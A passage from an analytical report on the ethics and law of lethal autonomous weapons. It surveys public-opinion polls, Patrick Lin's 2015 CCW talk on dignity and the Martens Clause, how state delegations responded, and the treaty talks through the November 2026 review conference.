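These disputes matter most to people who believe autonomous weapons are already illegal. States that want a new treaty do not need to resolve them, because they can ban a weapon for any reason they agree on. Human Rights Watch's best precedent, the protocol on blinding lasers, came about this way. ICRC lawyers and others appealed to the Martens Clause in the early 1990s, and states then wrote a new rule. But the concern was a specific eye injury that doctors could not treat, and an autonomous weapon that fires ordinary ammunition causes no comparable injury.

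### Measuring the public conscience

Lin suggested surveys as one way to "take the temperature" of the public conscience. He thought the results were important evidence but could not settle the ethical question, because the public may be uninformed or support racist and sexist policies. Doing ethics "by survey alone" seemed to him the same mistake as doing it by numbers alone.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, ran the best-known poll at the time. YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans in May 2013. It first told them that several nations were developing weapons that could "independently make targeting and firing decisions", and asked how they felt about the trend towards using them in war. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that 55% were opposed (39% strongly), 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. YouGov also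 asked about a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take life, which 53% supported and 19% opposed, with 28% unsure.

Carpenter varied the wording to check whether the phrase "killer robots" affected the answers. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), she reported that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, with the strongest opposition among troops on active duty. This is some evidence that people's dislike of the weapons does not come only from ignorance of war. Those in favour mostly hoped to save American lives, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

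Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, doubted that such polls measure a fixed moral judgement. In a 2016 article in *Research & Politics*, he reported survey experiments that gave Americans more context before asking for their opinion. Support for developing the weapons rose when people thought other countries were developing them, and support for using them rose when the weapons would protect American troops. Carpenter criticized the article. CNAS's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) introduces Horowitz's post in reply.

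Later polls support Horowitz. In a Gallup survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous AI weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% were in favour if other nations developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) pointed out that American defence officials describe the competition in much the same way. Answers also depend heavily on the question asked. Rocco, in *New Poll*, reported for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment". A person can agree with that and still want the weapons in case China builds them.

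Campaigners have found larger majorities abroad. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) described a poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, which the market research company Ipsos carried out in December 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Asked about the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 62% were opposed, 21% in favour and 17% not sure.

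The newest large survey asked about autonomous killing separately from other military uses of AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. They rated six uses, from advice on non-lethal tasks to fully autonomous lethal force, which was the least popular in every country. But people's views of military AI overall depended more on whether they thought AI was beneficial in general than on any principle about machines and killing. Jungherr and colleagues call the public "conditionally permissive".

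The polls therefore show that dislike of machines that kill by themselves is widespread and fairly stable, but that many people would set it aside if a rival had such machines. The dislike may still be a matter of conscience, since people make exceptions to moral rules when they are afraid. But the polls are weak support for calling the weapons evil in themselves, because nobody who believed that would change their mind on hearing that China was building them.

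Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* gives more weight to open letters and statements by experts, which it says "reflect conscience even better than surveys do" because experts have thought about the issue more deeply. This partly answers Lin's worry about uninformed opinion, but people who sign open letters are not a random sample even of experts. The report also urges governments to express opposition in order "further to develop the existing public conscience", so campaigners are trying to create some of the opinion that the report cites as evidence.

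### The "yuck" factor and the example of landmines

Lin warned that unless people define these principles more precisely, appeals to them "merely collapse into a 'yuck' factor", a vague aversion with little reasoning behind it. He said this feeling has often proved wrong in the past, as when people opposed organ transplants and blood transfusions.

Lin's examples are one-sided, because revulsion also helped bring about the bans on poison gas and on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. Coupland noted that states had banned chemical and biological weapons even though nobody had an objective definition of an "abhorrent" weapon. When Coupland's own project offered states a precise definition, with percentages, they declined it. States have not usually needed the clarity Lin asked for, although it would help them tell a sound moral reaction from a prejudice.

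Lin next raised the concern that a principle broad enough to condemn autonomous weapons might condemn other things as well. Cyberweapons often attack autonomously and spread indiscriminately, and they can cause physical harm, yet they had received almost no attention in the debate. He also said that they "cannot be stopped". That claim is too strong, since the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, had a built-in date after which it stopped spreading. But the comparison is a fair way to test whether critics are consistent. They can be consistent by objecting only to machines that select people to kill, which most cyberweapons do not do, or by accepting limits on cyberweapons too.

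His other example was the self-driving car, which may have to choose in an emergency between hitting one person and hitting five. Lin said that, on some accounts, a car that can make such a decision violates the right to life and human dignity. An important difference is that engineers build the car to avoid killing anyone, while an army buys the weapon to attack people. The German ruling on hijacked aircraft fits the car better than the weapon, because it concerned sacrificing innocent people to save a larger number. A ban on autonomous weapons would threaten self-driving cars only if its supporters justified it on the grounds that no machine may ever make a decision that results in a death.

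Lin ended by asking critics to explain why autonomous weapons are inhumane as clearly as others had done for banned weapons. Anti-personnel mines are indiscriminate and kill or maim many children. Nuclear weapons are also indiscriminate and kill in horrific ways. He allowed that fear of a dystopian future could also be a legitimate reason for a ban if someone could explain and defend it.

The demand is fair, but the standard set by landmines is hard for this objection to meet. Surgeons could count the amputations that mines caused, but the people killed by a perfectly discriminating autonomous weapon would have the same wounds as any other soldiers. The objection is to who or what decided to shoot them, which hospitals cannot record. In *The road less travelled*, Blanchard (2024) still found the promise of ethics for the debate "far from being realized" and called for work to clarify its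 role in regulation.

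## How delegations and campaigners responded, and what followed to 2026

Fourteen states took part in the session on human rights and ethics, though the Holy See spoke only before the panel. Written texts survive from the United States and from five other participants listed in UNODA's *Réunion d’experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d’armes létales autonomes*: the Holy See, Cuba, France, Ghana and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). The main source for the other states is Wareham's summary, which is based partly on notes that Docherty, a panellist, took with a student.

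No speaker in Wareham's summary replies to Lin by name, nor do the American and ICRAC speakers in their own texts. The US delegation thanked "the panel of experts" and discussed what "some" had said about the Martens Clause. A delegate who seems to be responding to Lin's argument may therefore have been responding to Heyns or Docherty, or reading a position their government had brought to Geneva.

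### The American view of the clause

The U.S. delegation called the Martens Clause "germane" but denied that it outlaws autonomous weapons as a category. It said the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", let alone one that does not yet exist, and only recognizes that the customary principles of the law of war apply where no specific rule does. A weapon is lawful unless some rule forbids it, and the delegation did not see how custom could forbid autonomous weapons while states still disagreed about what they were.

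This is close to the position Britain took in the nuclear weapons case, except that the Americans conceded that humanity and the public conscience might, "as time and practice develops", indicate emerging norms and customs. Public feeling could therefore come to matter in law, but only once states had begun to act on it. The concession is limited, because a customary rule is hard to establish against the opposition of the states that have the technology. According to Wareham, the United States and Israel were the only countries at the meeting that explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons.

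The American delegation also wanted to keep law and ethics apart, as Switzerland had urged on Tuesday. It warned that confusing what the law forbids with what is "morally undesirable" could stall the talks in "a morass of hypotheticals". This is good advice for reading the Martens Clause, which makes the two easy to confuse. But the delegation recommended weapons reviews, and the legal part of the American review covers only whether a weapon is meant to cause superfluous injury, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a banned class. A machine that fires ordinary bullets at lawful targets would pass, even if many people thought it immoral. The delegation also mentioned wider reviews of safety and policy, but each government would conduct those by its own standards.

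The delegation listed several ethical objections that others had raised. Autonomous weapons might make it easier to go to war, might lack the mercy that sometimes restrains a soldier where the law does not, and might be incapable of the complex judgements that battle requires. The delegation called these "technical challenges", which is odd in the case of mercy. Engineers could program a robot to spare people in circumstances they specify, but Heyns valued a commander's freedom to hold back for reasons nobody had specified.

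The Americans said that such questions make sense only for a particular weapon, used for a particular purpose in a particular context. Autonomous weapons might, for instance, make governments more willing to send peacekeepers or stop atrocities when they would hesitate to risk their own soldiers. Accepting this approach means rejecting the idea that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, since that would make them wrong in every context. Yet American policy at the time did set a general rule. Unless senior officials approved an exception, autonomous weapons under human supervision could defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks but could not select humans as targets. The delegation attributed this rule to technical challenges, not to dignity. In 2026, the ICRC was still asking states to write a similar rule into law.

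The Americans ended their statement by calling dignity an important part of the discussion. They added that any argument about it must allow for "the violence to human dignity inherent in armed conflict", whatever the weapon. Lin had made much the same point when he asked why a machine's clean shot should be less dignified than a human's messy one. In the next day's editorial, Acheson accepted the Americans' point about war but repeated the claim Lin had asked critics to explain, writing that there is "something particularly undignified—and inhumane" about machine violence.

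### Greece's doubt

Greece had raised the legal problem the day before, in the session on the law of war, with a thought experiment very similar to Lin's. Its delegate imagined a future weapon that complies fully with the law and is more precise than one under human control, and asked what the legal basis for banning it would be (Permanent Mission of Greece in Geneva, *Statement by Greece at the CCW Meeting of Experts*, 2015). The precedent of blinding lasers would not help, because states banned those for causing superfluous injury, and the imagined weapon causes none. The delegate concluded that "what is left then is basically an ethical question, not a legal one."

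Greece was not comfortable with letting machines decide who lives and dies. But the only legal principle it could find to express this concern was the Martens Clause, and it asked whether such a general principle was enough to lead to new binding rules. "We have our doubts," the delegate said. In legal terms, Greece thought thorough weapons reviews were the only practical solution for the time being. It added that meaningful human control was not a legal norm.

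Greece was surely right if it meant that the clause does not oblige states to write a new treaty, but its doubt is less convincing if it meant that the clause could not give them a reason to write one. Greece itself had ethical misgivings, and governments can put an ethical objection into a treaty if enough of them share it. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in the same session. Its speaker said that military lawyers had called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unwise each time, and that states had adopted them anyway. The organization also said that autonomous weapons were "clearly not an IHL issue" (international humanitarian law) but one where morality counted for far more. Greece could have agreed with that, but it drew the opposite conclusion.

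### Whose dignity, and whose law

Canada asked the panel whether to view autonomous weapons as "independent, human-like agents", which both Lin and Zawieska had warned against. It also asked "what about the dignity of those whose lives could be saved" by using them. Wareham records no answer to either question.

A defender of dignity can answer the second question with the German ruling on hijacked aircraft. The judges treated dignity as a limit on what the state may do to a person, rather than something the state must protect as much as possible. The air force could not kill the passengers to save people on the ground, even though those people had dignity too. On this view, if someone dies because an army gave up a weapon, the army has not treated that person as an object.

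This reply is weaker for civilians in a war zone. Suppose human gunners attacking a column of soldiers would kill ten bystanders by mistake, and a machine would kill two. Using the machine would spare eight bystanders without sacrificing any innocent person to save them. A critic who would still forbid it has to hold that the soldiers' claim to have a human decide whether to kill them outweighs those eight lives. Heyns was willing to accept additional deaths of this kind, but Canada was right to ask about them.

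Russia's contribution is harder to interpret. It called the clause "an integral part of customary international law", as the International Court of Justice had in 1996. In Wareham's summary, Russia then said that the clause provides "a very significant barrier" to limiting the development of the weapons. This is presumably a slip for a barrier that limits their development, because the campaign was pleased by Russia's interest in the clause. The day before, Russia had warned that sorting weapons into good and bad would open "Pandora's box" and produce criteria from outside the law of war. The two remarks are consistent if Russia saw the clause as part of existing law and supported it without wanting to add a ban.

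On Monday, China had used the language that Lin warned about, calling the "prospect of cold-blooded killing" by autonomous weapons "worrisome". In Lin's session it argued instead that nobody should assume the existing law of war applies to these weapons, because that assumption could legitimize them. Ireland had said on Wednesday that the decisive questions might be whether the weapons are acceptable under "the principles of humanity", and on what conditions. On Thursday it said that human rights bodies should also take up the subject, and Brazil asked what the Human Rights Council should do. This was a practical suggestion because the council, unlike the CCW, can decide by majority vote.

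Maurás ended the session by saying that the question appeared to be "not can we do it, but should we do it?" Lin had similarly distinguished technical objections from objections of principle.

### The Holy See and Ghana

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, whose address Vatican Radio (2015) published in full, said that the law of war was necessary but "certainly not sufficient" for judging these weapons. He granted that all wars are "a step backwards from human dignity", a point the Americans made later that morning, but thought that a war fought on one side by machines alone could make the dehumanization worse. Citing the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he said that meeting another person face to face awakens our sense of moral responsibility.

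Lin's comparison with bullets does not affect this argument, because Tomasi was describing what happens to the people who fight and did not expect respect from the machine. But the argument also applies to artillery crews and bomber pilots, who do not see the faces of the people they kill either, so it does not distinguish autonomous weapons from other ways of killing at a distance.

Tomasi's remarks on responsibility bear more directly on Lin's proposal that a state could name someone to answer for whatever the weapon does. Tomasi agreed that the authority that put the machine into action would clearly bear overall responsibility. But he expected that it could always blame a bug, a technical failure or scrambled communications, and that this impunity might make the weapons more attractive. Lin's rule could work only if it excluded these excuses, which would make it harsher on the named officer.

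The Holy See wanted to prohibit weapons that can both kill and escape effective human control. Tomasi said autonomy itself was not the main concern. The proposed ban is narrower than one on every machine that selects a target, and it avoids the objection that navies already use automatic guns against missiles, as long as those guns are under effective human control.

Speaking publicly on the subject for the first time, Ghana said that states must ban the weapons "before they are fully developed" and asked them to move from self-preservation towards "human dignity for humanity as a whole". This use of dignity refers to humanity collectively rather than to the individual being targeted. Heyns, Tomasi and Ghana had by then used "dignity" in at least three senses in one morning, which supports Lin's complaint that the word was vague.

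### The campaigners

ICRAC's speaker, Guglielmo Tamburrini, made an ethical argument from consequences rather than from dignity or the Martens Clause. In *ICRAC statement on Overarching issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, Tamburrini (2015) said computer scientists agreed that no autonomous weapon based on current or foreseeable technology could distinguish targets and weigh harms as well as an experienced commander. He added that security experts feared swarms of such weapons would start an arms race and destabilize the world, "up to and including the nuclear domain". Tamburrini accepted that the weapons might reduce the risk to soldiers, but thought the dangers to humanity far outweighed this benefit.

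Lin had set aside objections like the warning about foreseeable technology. But Tamburrini said that the security objection would persist even if the weapons came to comply fully with the law, and an arms race might well be worse if they worked perfectly. Like an objection based on dignity, this argument would still hold if the technology improved, but it does not require anyone to define dignity. It does depend on a forecast of how states will behave, which others can dispute.

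Most of the campaign continued to talk about dignity, citing Heyns. In closing remarks on Friday, Article 36 (2015) said the most fundamental concern was the moral one of letting machines decide when to use force, and credited Heyns with the point that this is an "affront to human dignity". The same day, Austria asked that the next stage of the talks examine the Martens Clause along with meaningful human control. The United States preferred a document on weapons reviews, as an interim step that would not endorse autonomous weapons.

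### How others described Lin's talk

Wareham wrote one sentence on the talk, saying that Lin discussed ethical questions about the right to life "by examining possible implications on human dignity". This is accurate but doesn't mention his doubts. The short summary on the Stanford CIS website wrongly attributes the critics' claim about dignity to Lin, and is more misleading because it appears under his own byline.

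Someone who relied on the Stanford summary would mistakenly count Lin as a supporter of the dignity argument, alongside Heyns and Docherty. The mistake is easy to make because Lin did say that dignity could outweigh security and that the critics' claims seemed reasonable. But he also questioned the argument, and counting him as a supporter makes the panel seem to have agreed on it.

Biontino presented his 27-page report on the discussions on Friday. In a UN Geneva press release, he described a wide consensus to concentrate on "tangible issues that have the potential to lead to common understandings". The release lists ethics and human rights among the week's subjects, but mentions neither dignity nor the clause. The campaign drew a stronger conclusion from the same discussions, with Wareham writing that the question of whether the weapons contravene the principles of humanity and the public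 conscience "will need to be answered".

### From informal talks to guiding principles

In November 2015 the parties agreed to hold a third experts' meeting the following April, again under Biontino, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015). Ethics and human rights came up again on the Thursday of the April meeting. Acheson's *Out from the shadows* (2016) begins its account of that day with a letter from a retired US Air Force Reserve captain, who wrote that people who act "from afar and from the shadows" do more harm than good. Like Tomasi's remark, this one is about distance, and it applies just as well to a drone with a human pilot.

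The three informal meetings produced reports for the parties to the CCW, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. Ariadna Pop, who criticized the dignity argument in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), noted there that certain parties had adopted Heyns's reasoning in the new group. By July 2018, Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a ban and was urging all governments to adopt one to comply with the Martens Clause.

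The Holy See also drew on the clause. In March 2019 Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic asked the experts how autonomous weapons could "respond to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", according to McIntyre, who covered the speech for Catholic News Service. Lin's comparison with bullets applies here too, because the clause binds the states and armies that fight, not their weapons. A better question is whether commanders can still follow these principles after letting a machine choose the target. The Vatican's wording later came closer to this. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, calling for a moratorium, told the experts that the weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities", Fox News reported.

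In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. According to their introduction, "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work, but none of the eleven mentions human dignity or the Martens Clause. The group restated the clause in the conclusions of its 2019 report without saying what it implied for any weapon, so the United States could accept the sentence as easily as the campaigners could.

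The principles do cover accountability. One holds that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Of the three things that Lin said critics demand in the name of dignity, this was the easiest for governments to agree on, since they could support it whether or not they wanted a ban. The list has no similar principle on respect for the person under attack.

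Two other principles match concerns in Lin's talk. Under one, states should not anthropomorphize the technology when they make policy, as both he and Zawieska had advised. Under the other, policy should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology. Lin had worried about how a ban would affect civilian industry. Neither speaker is credited in the principles, and by 2019 many other people had made both points.

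### The review conference of November 2026

According to Travers (2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*), by the autumn of 2026 the group had a text that states could use as the basis of a future instrument. The parties were due to decide in November what to do with it. Løvold (2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*) reported two plans for turning the talks into treaty negotiations. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

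On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which Løvold took as evidence of broad political support for controls. The vote is at least some evidence of the emerging norms that the Americans had mentioned in 2015, but it is weaker evidence of customary law, because a government can vote for controls and keep developing the weapons until those controls exist.

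The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, and Ziegler (2026) described the outcome as minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the conference reached a compromise on 20 November. The governmental experts will continue to write rules until 2028 and are to recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

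The experts must agree on the instrument by consensus, so any government that still holds the view the United States took in 2015 can block an article that treats the Martens Clause as grounds for a ban. A reference to the clause in the preamble would be much easier to accept, since the CCW's own preamble has included one since 1980.
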